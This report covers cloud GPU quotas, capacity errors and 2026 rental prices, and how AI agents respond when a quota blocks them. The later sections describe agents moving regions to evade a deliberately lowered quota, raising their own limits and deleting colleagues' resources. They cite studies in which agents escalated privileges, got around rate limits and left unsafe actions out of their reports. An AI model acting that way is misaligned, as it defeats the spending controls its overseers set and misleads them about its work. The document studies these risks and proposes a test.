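A request that gets past throttling and fits within the quota can still fail, because a quota doesn't reserve hardware. Google Cloud warns that quotas "don't guarantee that resources are always available". Each region is divided into zones, which are separate data centers or groups of them. A project with quota for the region us-central1 can still be unable to start a machine in the zone us-central1-a because that zone has run out of hardware. The same request might succeed in us-central1-f.

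### Capacity errors and quota errors

Each provider has different error codes for the two problems.

| Provider | Quota error | Capacity error |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | VcpuLimitExceeded or InstanceLimitExceeded | InsufficientInstanceCapacity |
| Google Cloud | QUOTA_EXCEEDED | ZONE_RESOURCE_POOL_EXHAUSTED |
| Azure | Quota exceeded | AllocationFailed or ZonalAllocationFailed |

Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting resource availability errors* states that capacity errors are unrelated to quota and apply only to the resources in the failed request at the time it was sent. Raising the quota therefore does not fix them.

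Quota and capacity errors are easy to confuse because their wording is similar. Google Cloud can report an exceeded quota as "Resource exhausted", and its capacity error also contains the word "exhausted". The quota error can also carry the code 429, which Azure uses for throttling. A script that looks only for the word "exhausted" will sometimes wait for hardware when it needs more quota. In *Zone resource pool and Quotas exhausted*, the user RespiceFinem describes getting both errors on one project. Google had no capacity for a group of machines in any of the European zones the user tried, and a separate attempt to build a disk image failed because it exceeded a quota of eight N2 vCPUs in europe-west1. More N2 quota might have fixed the disk image build, but it would not have made the machines available.

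AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance launch issues* recommends responding to a capacity error by waiting a few minutes, leaving the zone unspecified, choosing another machine type or requesting fewer machines at once. A customer who can't get 15 machines in one request might get them in three requests for five each. Some software retries before the agent sees the error. For example, the sample message in AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InsufficientInstanceCapacity errors* includes "reached max retries: 4".

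Azure and Google sometimes go further and name an alternative. According to Microsoft, an Azure refusal may list other machine sizes available in the same zone, or other zones that have the requested size. An agent can use these in its next command, but it should check the cost first because a substitute may be larger than the original. In one of Google's examples, a customer who can't get 80 machines with 224 vCPUs each tries 160 machines with 128 each. The total rises from 17,920 vCPUs to 20,480, so the customer needs more quota and probably pays more.

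Conditions in the request can also cause an apparent shortage. Azure returns the error OverconstrainedAllocationRequest when it can't meet all of them together, such as a particular machine size and placement close to the customer's other machines. Dropping a condition may let the launch succeed.

Capacity errors can affect machines the customer already has. AWS and Azure both warn that a stopped machine may fail to restart for lack of capacity. An agent that stops its GPU machines overnight to save money may be unable to restart them in the morning, which gives the agent or its supervising engineer a reason to leave them running.

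### The least-of-three rule

The number of GPUs an agent can obtain is

min(R, Q, C)

where R is the number it requests, Q the number its remaining quota allows and C the number of suitable GPUs that the provider has free. The smallest of the three is the binding limit.

The agent originally requested four machines with 96 vCPUs each. If they are AWS's p4d.24xlarge machines, which have eight A100 GPUs each, R is 32. With an unused P quota of 256 vCPUs, the account can run two of them, so Q is 16. If AWS has ten machines free, C is 80. The agent can obtain 16 GPUs, and the quota stops it from getting more.

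Cloudsoft found a P quota of 804 vCPUs in one account, which allows eight machines with 64 GPUs in total, so Q is 64. If AWS has only one machine free, C is 8, and the agent can obtain only eight GPUs even if the quota is raised.

These results hold only if the agent accepts fewer machines than it asked for. In its original command, it asked for four and no fewer, so it would get none in either case. If it followed AWS's advice and split the request, it would get two machines in the first case and one in the second, and AWS would charge for them while the training job waited for the rest.

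An agent can look up its quota before it sends a request, but it usually has to attempt a launch to find out whether enough GPUs are available. It may also see only one problem at a time, so an agent that waits a week for a higher quota can find on its next launch that the machines were never available.

### How scarce rented GPUs were in 2026

AWS adjusts the prices for booking GPU machines in Capacity Blocks based on supply and demand, so they give some indication of scarcity. The table shows the prices from *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* that took effect in July 2026 and are due for an update in October. The prices exclude AWS's separate regions for US government customers. The last column counts the locations, including those regions, where *Capacity Blocks for ML* lists each machine type.

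| GPU and AWS machine type | Price per GPU-hour, US | Price per GPU-hour, elsewhere | Locations, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 (p6-b300.48xlarge) | $14.04 | None listed | 6 |
| B200 (p6-b200.48xlarge) | $12.36 | $12.36 | 6 |
| H200 (p5en.48xlarge) | $6.87 | $6.24 | 12 |
| H100 (p5.48xlarge) | $5.19 | $4.72 | 12 |
| A100 (p4d.24xlarge) | $1.48 | Not offered | 3 |

Newer chips cost more partly because they are faster, so price changes over time are more informative than price levels. Techstrong IT reported that in January AWS raised the hourly price of a p5en machine in most regions from about $36.18 to $41.61, or 15%. Converge Digest put the July increase at about 20%. A p5.48xlarge in Ohio cost $31.46 an hour in March 2025 and $41.53 after July 2026, a 32% rise for a chip by then two generations old. H100s also cost 10% more in the US than elsewhere, which may mean supply was tighter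 there, although AWS gives no reason.

Nvidia expected shortages to continue. Chief executive Jensen Huang said on its August earnings call that the company "needs a lot more" supply. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia indicated worldwide production could fall about $100 billion short of customer demand in 2027.

Rents on the wider market were more erratic. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reported in April that an hour on a Blackwell chip (the generation that includes the B200) cost $4.08, up 48% in two months. H200 rents more than doubled from January to late October, according to the price tracker Ornn, but two reports of its data give different figures. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, gives rises of 143% for the H200, 54% for the H100 and 9% for the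 A100. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100, and says the range of 9% to 143% compares rents with what they would have been under steady depreciation, so the iXBT figures may not be simple price rises.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in the GPU market in November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which summarizes that report, says B200 hourly rents fell 8.8% between November 8 and 24 before recovering slightly. Rents for the B200, H100 and H200 rose in the week to November 28, while the B300's fell, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

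All of this is indirect evidence of an agent's chances of getting a GPU. High prices mean that buyers are competing for GPUs, but they don't measure the share of launches that fail, and much of the rental market is outside the three big providers. Reports of failures are mostly anecdotal. Advania, an IT services company, describes frequent AllocationFailed errors in Azure's UK South region, where it says Microsoft had also stopped automatically approving new quota requests. Its account is undated and draws on customers' public comments.

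### Reservations, Capacity Blocks and queued starts

Customers can reserve capacity in advance to avoid a failed launch, at the risk of paying for machines they don't use. An On-Demand Capacity Reservation at AWS costs the same as running the machines. In an example from AWS's *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing*, a customer reserves 20 machines and runs 15, and the other five appear on the bill as unused reservation. A reservation requires enough quota, and the provider must have the machines free when the customer makes the reservation, so it can't get around a shortage that already exists.

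A tool that AWS publishes for managing computing jobs checks whether machines are free by briefly reserving them before it launches anything. It sets the reservation to expire after two minutes for virtual desktops and five minutes for large computing jobs, because AWS charges for reservations even when they are unused. An agent that used the same check without an expiry time could leave a reservation running at the full price of the machines.

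AWS (2026) allows Capacity Blocks of one to 64 machines for up to six months, booked as much as eight weeks ahead. Some can start within 30 minutes. AWS charges the whole price in advance and doesn't allow cancellations.

Machines in a Capacity Block don't count against the On-Demand quota, so an agent with an On-Demand P quota of 0 could still run P machines this way. But the blocks have their own quotas, which default to 0, so a new account can't buy a block until somebody obtains a quota for it. AWS Fundamentals lists these quotas as adjustable. Classmethod's *キャパシティブロック予約を利用して P5 系 インスタンスを起動する際に、考慮する制限値を教えてください* (2024) quotes AWS's definition of the P5 quota as the maximum number of vCPUs in concurrently active blocks per region. A second quota covers the whole organization.

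After that, the quota limits the number of machines but not the length of the booking. AWS gives the example of a customer who booked four p5.48xlarge machines for 48 hours in 2025 and paid $6,041 plus operating system charges. At the July 2026 price, the same booking costs $7,973. If AWS had a six-month block available, booking the same four machines for 182 days would cost about $726,000 and use no more quota. Booking 64 machines for the same period would cost $11.6 million.

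Unlike on-demand machines, a Capacity Block has a total price that is fixed before the purchase, and AWS shuts its machines down when the block ends. Noticing an oversized order an hour later doesn't reduce the bill. However, AWS charges the customer within 12 hours and releases the block if the payment fails, so a company card with a low limit could stop such an order.

Google advises customers who can't get standard machines to try Spot or Flex-start machines, which draw on different pools of capacity. A Flex-start request can wait in a queue until machines become free, so the agent doesn't have to keep retrying. But the machines may start, and begin to cost money, after the agent has moved on to another plan or its user has stopped work for the day. An agent that finds GPUs elsewhere while it waits has to cancel the queued request, or it may pay for both.

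### Whether scarcity makes quotas irrelevant

If a provider has no H100s free, an agent can't launch any, whether its quota is eight or 800. A generous GPU quota is still a risk during a shortage, because the customer can't control how long the shortage lasts or where it applies.

Capacity can change within minutes, and an agent can keep trying for as long as it runs. A script that tries every five minutes makes 288 attempts a day. If machines become free at 3 a.m. on a Saturday, only the quota limits how many the script gets. Capacity can also change over months, so a company that relied on the shortage in the spring would have been less protected in November, even if it hadn't changed its own settings.

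Shortages differ between zones and regions, so an agent with quota in ten regions can search them all and needs to find free machines in only one. It might also turn to GPU suppliers outside the three big providers, where the account's quotas don't apply.

GPU shortages also don't prevent an agent from running large numbers of ordinary machines, though these can run out too. In *Sudden VM unavailability in us-central-1?*, an undated thread on a Google developer forum, a user reports that E2, N1 and N2 machines were unavailable for days in four zones of us-central1. The user could still launch T2D machines, another ordinary type. Google counts T2D vCPUs under their own quota, so a T2D quota of 0 would have blocked that launch even though the hardware was available.

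A shortage that raises prices also makes a given quota more expensive to fill. The quota for P5 Capacity Blocks is measured in vCPUs rather than dollars, so a customer who has kept the same quota since March 2025 could be billed 32% more in Ohio after July 2026 for the same machines and hours.

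## How agents respond to quota errors

When AWS refuses the request for four GPU machines, the agent reads the error message and decides what to do next. It can respect the limit or get around it. Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of what agents choose to do after a quota error. The available evidence comes from studies of other kinds of refusal and from the instructions that cloud providers write for agents.

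### What the error messages contain

A new AWS account that requests a small GPU machine gets an error such as "You have requested more vCPU capacity than your current vCPU limit of 0 allows", followed by a link for requesting a higher limit. This example comes from *Unable to create an Windows-server 2022 instance with instance type G4dn.xlarge*, a post on AWS's forum. AWS's *Seeing An error occurred (VcpuLimitExceeded) in slurm_resume.log*, a help page for its cluster software, also recommends requesting an increase. Red Hat's *Cluster installation failed with error code OCM3034* covers the same message in an account with a limit of 32 vCPUs, but recommends freeing up capacity first.

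Azure's quota error includes the minimum new limit needed. In an example from Microsoft, a subscription is using all 200 cores of its quota for one machine family and needs eight more. The error lists the current limit, the current usage, the eight extra cores and the minimum new limit, 208. A similar error in a support article by the software company D2iQ ends with a link for requesting the increase, so an agent gets both the number to request and a way to request it.

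Both of these Azure errors have the code OperationNotAllowed, which looks like a permission problem. Microsoft's *QuotaExceeded error when scaling virtual machine scale sets* shows almost the same text under the code QuotaExceeded. An agent that read only the code might respond differently to the two codes.

Another Azure error appears when a resource group, a container for related resources, has reached its quota. The message in Microsoft's *Resolve errors for resource quotas* ends with "please delete some resources of this type before creating a new one". An agent could take this as permission to delete something, but the message doesn't show which resources are idle or who owns them.

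Google Cloud's messages are shorter. In the forum post *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a user reported the error "Quota GPUS_ALL_REGIONS exceeded. Limit: 0.0 globally", which doesn't include a remedy. Google Cloud's *GPU quota errors* warns that the console may show a generic name, such as GPUS_PER_GPU_FAMILY, instead of the quota the customer needs to raise. An agent that relied on the generic name could request the wrong increase.

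None of these messages gives the reason for the limit. A limit of 0 looks the same whether it is AWS's default for a new account or an administrator set it to keep agents away from GPUs. The messages can also omit facts that would save an agent effort. In *Can't create instances with GPUs*, a Google Cloud user asked whether GPUs were in high demand. A reply explained that free-trial accounts can't add GPUs or request more quota, and the user complained about what the error message had left out.

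### Six possible responses

Suppose the agent requests four 96-vCPU machines in an AWS region where its quota for P instances is 256 vCPUs. AWS refuses the request because the quota covers only two of them. The agent then has at least six options, some of which it can combine.

| Response | Effect on spending | Effect on the limit's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and report | No new charges, but machines already running keep billing | The limit holds and a person decides what to do |
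| Delete idle resources | Falls, until the agent uses the freed quota | The limit holds |
| Use fewer or smaller machines | Lower per hour, but the job may take longer | The limit holds |
| Retry | No new machine charges until a launch succeeds | The limit holds, but the launch may come when nobody is watching |
| Change region or service | Can exceed what the first quota allowed | The agent gets around the limit |
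| File an increase request | None until somebody uses the new quota | The provider may raise the limit for the whole account |

Using fewer machines keeps the agent within its quota but may not save any money. If the job divides evenly, two machines running for 20 hours use the same 40 machine-hours as four running for ten. The quota halves the rate of spending, which gives the agent's user ten more hours to notice a mistake.

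Deleting idle resources saves money, at least at first. It is the only one of the six responses that can destroy someone's work, because an idle machine may hold the only copy of a colleague's results.

Retrying can't help in this example, since four machines exceed the quota even in an otherwise empty account. But if the quota were 400 vCPUs and a colleague were using some of it, the agent's retries would succeed as soon as the colleague's machines stopped. If that happened on a Friday evening, the four GPU machines could run all weekend.

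If the agent also has 256 vCPUs of quota in a second region, it can run two machines in each region for its total of four. Whether this defeats the limit depends on why the limit is there. If both quotas are defaults that nobody in the company has looked at, the agent hasn't overridden anyone's decision, though the account can now spend twice as fast. If an administrator lowered the first region's quota to contain the agent but overlooked the second, the agent has undone that decision. Moving to another supplier has the same effect.

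Requesting a quota increase is free, but the higher quota stays in place after the job ends, and other users of the account can use the extra capacity. The request may also fail. The Google Cloud user with a limit of 0 requested a single GPU from the command line and was automatically rejected. An agent in that position would have to choose another option.

### Evidence from other kinds of refusal

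The closest evidence comes from benchmarks of infrastructure agents, which don't measure how agents respond to quota errors. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) compared agents that managed Azure virtual machines through the command line, an SDK, infrastructure code (files that describe the desired setup) and the web console. The console agent succeeded in 67% of its updates to existing machines and did much worse at creating new ones. For updates, the command-line and SDK agents had to run extra commands to find out what was already there, which led to more errors. An agent that has reached a quota needs the same kind of information to work out which machines are idle, so it may make similar mistakes.

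*InfraBench* (2026) gives each agent three attempts at 12 tasks, such as recovering a hung database node. The testers provision a fresh environment for every attempt, and if provisioning fails, they repeat it without recording a score. A quota error at that stage would therefore not affect an agent's results.

Some 2026 studies examine how agents behave after a refusal, though none is about quotas. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, with and without security restrictions such as blocked websites and read-only folders. They didn't tell the agents about the restrictions, which appeared only as ordinary errors.

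On the 82 tasks that were still solvable under the strictest settings, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, while the share of runs that stopped early hardly changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%. Agents that ran into a blocked website did so 10.5 times per run on average. On two tasks, each run 100 times under each setting, the restrictions roughly tripled the median cost of running GPT-5.6 Luna. Almost all of the increase came from the agent building workarounds, such as compiling software it could not download.

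These agents had good reason to continue, because the tasks were solvable and nobody had told them to stop. The study's count of early stops is also narrow, because it includes only failed runs among the shortest tenth for their task. An agent that tried several workarounds and then reported failure would therefore probably count as having produced a wrong solution.

Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, looked for unsafe behavior by agents after harmless errors, including missing files, missing permissions and rate limits on websites. They found unsafe behavior of medium or high severity in 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), and the agents left about half of it out of their final reports. The same method found one such case in 406 successful runs without an error. A language model graded the runs. A second model checked 150 of the flagged runs and agreed that 82% of them contained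 unsafe behavior.

The rate-limit errors are the closest of these to a quota. A website refused to supply a file because it had supposedly received too many requests, and the researchers counted 44 cases of GPT-5 circumventing the refusal in 72 runs. The number depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The researchers counted 17 cases in 18 runs with HAL Generalist Agent and two in 18 with OpenAI's Codex. In one rate-limit run, an agent searched for other copies of the file, found the owner's contact details and sent an unsolicited email asking for it.

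*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found more restraint. When an access control blocked a path, coding agents stopped and reported the refusal in every run of that test. In another test, one agent sent seven requests before it gave up.

Developers sometimes design agents to keep trying after errors. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a system that responds to rate limits, timeouts and unavailable tools in the same way. It retries, substitutes an equivalent tool or plans around the problem, and stops when it runs out of options or exhausts its recovery budget. If a developer grouped quota errors with these failures, the agent might switch to another cloud region by design.

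### The providers' instructions for agents

Microsoft's *Azure Quotas* skill, a set of instructions for agents, recommends two of the six responses for the error QuotaExceeded: "Request increase or choose different region". It includes the command for filing a request, with an example that asks for 500 vCPUs, and advises asking for 20% more than the immediate need. It describes requests as free and usually approved automatically. Microsoft (2026) suggests using the skill before a big deployment or after a "mysterious provisioning failure".

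The skill lists preventing accidental over-provisioning as one purpose of quotas, but it doesn't include instructions to consider whether a refusal is serving that purpose or to ask the user before filing a request. It does require the agent to follow its instructions exactly, so an agent that moves to another region after an Azure quota error may be following Microsoft's instructions.

AWS publishes a skill for an agent that acts as a "persistent quota butler". The agent runs on a schedule, checks quotas and can request an increase without asking anyone if the request meets all of these conditions:

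- The quota is adjustable.
- No identical request is pending or recently closed.
- The new value is at most twice the current one.
- The customer has described a workload that uses the service.
- The customer hasn't marked the quota as sensitive.

If AWS denies a request, the agent must not resubmit it automatically.

The agent can't use this rule to obtain the first GPU quota in a new account, because twice zero is zero. In an account with a P quota of 256 vCPUs, it could request 512, enough for five of the 96-vCPU machines. The conditions don't limit the number of doublings, so three approved requests could take the quota from 256 to 2,048.

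*AWS Service Quota Agent* (Jamison, 2026) describes another AWS agent with a stricter rule. The tool, which is for startups, checks quotas across more than ten services and files a request only after the user confirms it.

Google's *gcloud CLI Skill for AI Agents* doesn't mention quotas. It requires human approval before an agent deletes resources, changes permissions or uses billing commands. After a quota error, an agent following the skill would need approval to delete an idle machine but not to try another region. The skill's list of prohibited commands doesn't include the one the forum user tried for requesting more quota. Google Cloud (2026) launched its collection of skills with thirteen entries, including one on cost optimization but none specifically on quotas.

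### A possible controlled test

A researcher could test how agents respond to quota errors by giving them the same task and varying only the error. The task might be the fine-tuning job, in a simulated AWS account where nothing costs money. The first launch would fail with one of three errors.

| Condition | Error | Responses that fit the error |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | VcpuLimitExceeded | Report, use fewer machines, or free the agent's own resources |
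| Capacity | InsufficientInstanceCapacity | Wait, request fewer machines, or try another zone or type |
| Permission | UnauthorizedOperation | Report |

The simulated account would have to allow all six responses. It would need a second region with unused quota, a colleague's idle machine, a smaller machine that could do the job slowly, and a working command for quota requests. Otherwise, an agent that stopped might have had no alternative.

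The researcher would label each of the agent's responses in order, and record what the agent left running and whether its final report described what it had done. The labels could be modeled on *DeployBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that install research software, which classifies what an agent does after a failed command as inspecting, adapting or looping. But "adapting" would be too broad for quotas, because it could cover both choosing a smaller machine and moving to another region.

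Three runs per condition would be too few. If agents changed region in 30% of runs after one type of error and 50% after another, then with 100 runs of each, the difference would be about three standard errors, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The comparison with capacity errors matters because persistence is often reasonable when hardware is short. In *Failing to create VM instance with GPU*, one user, zakaria47fs, describes trying different zones, times and configurations after Google Cloud reported that a machine was unavailable. If agents change region as often after quota errors as after capacity errors, they may be treating a quota as just another shortage.

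In 72 runs where GPT-5 lacked permission to read a file, Jha and colleagues counted 22 cases in which it used higher privileges than it had started with. This gives some reason to doubt that agents stop more often after permission errors than after quota errors. One might conjecture that they do, because a permission error more clearly reflects somebody's decision.

### Whether a clearer message would make agents stop

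An administrator can't change AWS's error message but could add a sentence such as "this limit is deliberate, stop here" to the agent's instructions. The administrator could also route the agent's AWS commands through a small program that adds the sentence to any quota error. No published test seems to show whether either would work.

In Davidovich and colleagues' experiment, a blocked website returned a bare "403" error, and agents often kept trying. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the access control returned the same code but labeled the request as blocked by a gate, and agents usually stopped. The label may explain the different results, but so may differences in the agents and tasks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also varied a file of written rules, and one agent's use of a credential it had found changed with the file, which suggests that instructions can have some effect.

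Other instructions can conflict with a request to stop. In a small pilot by Jha and colleagues, an agent that encountered a blocked website first stopped and recorded what it had found. It was running in a mode with instructions to continue until it reached its goal, so it resumed work and got around the block. An Azure agent could face a similar conflict if its administrator told it to stop at a quota but the instructions in Microsoft's skill were to request an increase or change region.

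AWS's quota skill already includes a more explicit instruction, which is that the agent should stop, report the error and "not try workarounds" if the AWS command-line tool fails. The same wording could apply to a quota, but an agent that stopped at every quota would often interrupt its user over a default that nobody in the company had chosen. A more useful instruction might include the quota, the reason for it and whom to ask, for example that the P quota is 256 vCPUs because of the training budget and that only the team's manager may approve more. The proposed test could compare this wording with the provider's original message and with a version that leaves out the link for requesting an increase.

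## How providers decide on requests for higher quotas

A provider may approve a small quota increase within minutes and without human review, while a large one can take days. AWS and Google Cloud also have systems that raise quotas as usage grows, sometimes without a request from the customer.

### Filing a request

Suppose the P quota in the company's AWS account is 256 vCPUs, and the agent needs 384 to run its four 96-vCPU machines. The command for requesting an increase requires only the service, the quota and the new value, and has no field for a reason, according to AWS's *request_service_quota_increase* documentation.

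AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* recommends asking for the vCPUs already in use, plus those planned, plus a buffer of 10% to 30%. An agent that plans to run four 96-vCPU machines, and has nothing else running, would ask for about 420 to 500 vCPUs. A quota of 480 or more would leave room for a fifth machine. The agent would need to make a separate request for each region.

AWS's *Requesting a quota increase* explains that AWS usually approves smaller increases automatically and sends larger ones to its support staff. The document doesn't give the size above which staff review a request. Support can grant a request in full, in part or not at all, and doesn't prioritize quota requests. An increase might take a couple of days to take effect.

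The agent can influence whether a person sees its request. While a request is pending, the agent can open a support case for it with the command documented in AWS's *CreateSupportCase* (2019). It can also rule out a support case when it files the request. AWS then marks the request as not approved, presumably unless the automated check can approve it. If Support handles the request, the agent may later see the status CASE_CLOSED, which doesn't show the outcome, so it has to read the correspondence or look up the applied quota.

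Google Cloud collects more information. A request through its API can include a justification as well as the quota, the region and the preferred value. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a contact email is required for an increase but optional for a decrease. Google Cloud's sample request, for 100 H100 GPUs in us-central1, uses the placeholder "My justification" as its justification. If a request needs review, Google emails an acknowledgement and later the decision. Combining several quotas in one request can slow the review.

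Google can also grant part of a request. Google Cloud's *Implement common use cases* describes a customer who has requested 100 CPUs and has a granted value of 50, but the "reconciling" field is still true, which means Google hasn't finished processing the request. An agent that planned around 50 CPUs might be acting too early.

Azure divides quotas into adjustable and non-adjustable. Customers can request more of an adjustable quota, such as the vCPUs for one machine family, through a web form. They enter either a new limit or the percentage of the quota that they want their current usage to represent. For example, a customer using 18 of 20 cores who enters 50% is requesting a limit of 36. Microsoft usually decides within a few minutes, and if it refuses, it provides a link for opening a support request. Non-adjustable quotas, such as the number of virtual machines, have a hard limit, and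 customers must ask Support to change them.

Raising the quota for one Azure machine family can also let an agent use more cores from other families. Microsoft's *Increase regional vCPU quotas* explains that Azure raises the regional total by the same amount as the family's quota. Suppose a pay-as-you-go subscription has the default quotas of 20 cores per region and 20 per family, and Microsoft grants 96 more cores for a GPU family. The regional total rises to 116, so until the GPU machine starts, an agent can fill the quotas of five ordinary families at once instead of one. A manager who agreed to one GPU machine may not have expected this.

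### The published criteria

Google Cloud discloses more than the other two providers about how it decides. It uses automated systems to evaluate most requests, based on the availability of resources, how long the customer has used Google Cloud, and other factors that it keeps secret to be fair to all customers and to prevent manipulation. Staff review some requests, and they also follow criteria but can consider a customer's particular circumstances. Google may ask for an advance payment, which it credits toward future charges.

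For quotas on the number of projects, Google Cloud's *How to request more project quota* also lists the customer's previous usage and any past penalties for abuse as factors. After a customer requests more project quota, Google Cloud's Trust & Safety team sends a confirmation and promises a reply in about two business days. Google doesn't give a typical time for GPU requests.

Google's API also has codes for why a project can't get an increase: a missing billing account, too little usage history, a quota that doesn't support increases, and "other". A customer can fix a missing billing account quickly, and enabling billing by itself raises the quotas for most Google services.

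AWS publishes less about its criteria. *Service Quotas Automatic Management* says AWS's human reviewers can consider additional context and account-specific factors, but AWS doesn't list those factors. The support staff who explained Cloudsoft's quota of 5 vCPUs cited the account's short history, so past usage probably matters for requests for increases too.

Microsoft's instructions for adjustable quotas don't list any criteria for approving increases. Hardware supply seems to be one, because Microsoft doesn't allow increases to some quotas and suggests trying another machine series or region. That fits Advania's report that automatic approvals ended in UK South.

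| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information required | Quota and new value | Quota, new value and contact email | Quota, and new limit or usage percentage |
| Automated decisions | Usually, for smaller increases | Most requests | Not specified, but usually within minutes |
| Human review | Larger increases | Some requests | Support request after a refusal |
| Published criteria | None specific | Resource availability and length of use, among others | None |
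| Published time | Up to a couple of days | None for GPUs | A few minutes, before any support request |

### Examples of rejected requests

Users tend to post about quota requests when they fail, so forum threads can show how refusals happen but not how common they are. The Google Cloud user who asked for a single GPU said it was for fine-tuning a Korean text-to-speech model. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, the user estimated 50 to 100 GPU-hours a month, costing about $35 to $140, and planned to have the machine shut down after an idle hour. Billing was active, but the console offered a new value "between 0 and 0", and a command-line request failed with a message that Google couldn't grant the quota "at this moment". The user couldn't tell whether the obstacle was a shortage of GPUs, the project's short history or something else.

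Another customer, Vo Van Nam DaNang Speech (2026), asked in *Quota increase for A100/A10 GPUs in West US 3/East US 2* for 24 to 48 cores of GPU machines to fine-tune a language model for finance research. The customer had $9,000 in Azure sponsorship credits, but Microsoft's automated tool kept rejecting the request. A volunteer moderator replied that sponsorship subscriptions aren't eligible for GPU machines, whatever their balance, and suggested a support ticket so that an engineer could consider the research purpose. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff also recommended asking for a manual review, but advised the customer to cite the credits and didn't mention the eligibility rule. The thread doesn't show which advice was right.

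Getting a request to a human reviewer can also be hard. In *A Student's Detailed 2-Day Journey*, a Google Cloud user who had passed an identity check waited nearly 72 hours for an answer about a GPU quota. Billing support then replied that it did not handle quotas and referred the student to sales. In *Quota Increase Instantly Denied After Request*, a developer on a $300 trial credit describes refusals within seconds. Those requests were for access to Anthropic's Claude models rather than GPUs, but the speed suggests that no person had read them.

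An agent that doesn't know why its request failed may resubmit it with a lower quota or a longer justification, but neither would help if the subscription is ineligible.

### Quotas that rise with usage

AWS can raise a quota without a request. It states that EC2 automatically increases On-Demand quotas based on usage. According to a reply in *description of automatic increase of spot instance quotas*, a thread on AWS's forum, the same is true of Spot quotas. The reply quotes an AWS FAQ that says AWS constantly monitors usage in each region, and adds that AWS doesn't seem to have documented its standards for an increase. Automatic increases may explain why some accounts have quotas hundreds of times the published default. They presumably can't raise a GPU quota of 0, because an account with no quota can't build up usage.

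AWS's automatic management feature goes further by filing requests for the customer. When it launched in October 2025, it only sent usage notifications (AWS, 2025). On November 25, AWS announced that it could also adjust quotas (AWS, 2025). Customers have to opt in and choose the "Notify and Auto-Adjust" mode. The system then files a request when usage of a supported quota passes 80% and again when it passes 95%. AWS doesn't publish how large an increase it requests.

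Suppose this mode covers the P quota in two accounts. In the account with a quota of 256 vCPUs, two 96-vCPU machines use 75% of it, so the system doesn't request an increase, even if AWS has just refused the agent's request for four machines. In the account where Cloudsoft found a quota of 804, eight such machines use 96%, so the system would request an increase even if the machines were idle and nobody needed a ninth.

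AWS handles automatic requests without a support case and may apply stricter criteria to them than to manual requests. According to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions*, a failed request is marked NOT_APPROVED with no detailed reason, but AWS may still approve a manual request for the same quota. Only some quotas support auto-adjustment, and customers have to look up the list for their own account and region.

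Wittig (2026), in *How to Monitor and Auto Adjust AWS Service Quotas?*, tested AWS's automatic quota adjustment by creating 50 interfaces in AppSync, an AWS service for application data, to reach the quota. The adjustment didn't work, and he was still waiting for AWS to explain why when he published his results in January. He tested only one quota once, two months after the feature launched, and AWS may have fixed the problem since. He also found that auto-adjustment wasn't available for any quota of DynamoDB, an AWS database service.

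Wittig reports that AWS's auto-adjustment system takes one to three hours to detect that usage has reached a quota, while AWS says notifications typically arrive within an hour. A runaway agent that fills its quota in seconds would therefore probably stay at the old limit for a while. Auto-adjustment is a bigger risk when machines run for days.

Google's equivalent, the quota adjuster, typically tries to raise a quota by 10% to 20% when peak usage has approached it over a certain period. Google doesn't publish the length of that period or how close usage has to come. The adjuster is available only for projects, folders and organizations with enough usage history to support a prediction, and customers have to enable it. Google can refuse the adjuster's requests, for example when it can't raise a quota beyond a certain value for that project or region. The adjuster doesn't request increases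 for quotas that the customer has capped manually.

The adjuster supports the quotas for GPUs per GPU family and GPUs (all regions), so it can raise both the regional and the global limits that apply to an H100 launch. When Google adds support for another quota, the adjuster starts to manage it in every project where the feature is on. An administrator who enabled the adjuster for network settings could later find it raising a quota on expensive machines.

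| | AWS usage-based growth | AWS Notify and Auto-Adjust | Google quota adjuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who turns it on | AWS | Customer | Customer |
| Trigger | Usage, with no published threshold | 80% and 95% of the quota | Peak usage near the quota |
| Size of increase | Not published | Not published | Typically 10% to 20% |
| Coverage | On-Demand and Spot quotas | Some adjustable quotas | Listed quotas, including some for GPUs |

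Customers can also write their own programs to request quota increases. Google Cloud's *Cloud Quotas API overview* suggests one that requests more whenever Compute Engine usage reaches 80% of the quota. A coding agent could write such a program in a few minutes, and the program could keep filing requests after the agent had finished its task.

AWS and Google both label the requests that their own systems file. AWS treats any request without the label as one that a user made manually, so an AI agent's request would look like a person's. But AWS records the identity behind each request, which would reveal the agent if it had its own credentials.

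### How a runaway workload could raise its own limit

If a workload always fills its quota and the provider keeps raising the quota by a fixed percentage, the limit grows exponentially. With a starting quota of Q₀ and increases of 15%, the middle of Google's typical range, the quota after n increases is

Q₀ × 1.15ⁿ

It doubles after five increases and quadruples after ten. At 10% it would take eight increases to double, and at 20% four.

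Suppose a project on Google Cloud has a quota of 80 H100s in one region, and an agent's script launches another eight-GPU machine whenever the quota allows. The table rounds each new quota down to a whole number of GPUs.

| Increases | Quota, in GPUs | Machines running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 1 | 92 | 11 |
| 2 | 105 | 13 |
| 5 | 158 | 19 |
| 10 | 315 | 39 |

The example assumes that somebody has enabled the adjuster, Google approves every request and has machines free, the global GPU quota always leaves enough room, and nobody notices the growing bill. During a GPU shortage, the approvals and the free machines are the least likely of these. The example is more realistic for ordinary CPUs, whose quotas the adjuster also supports.

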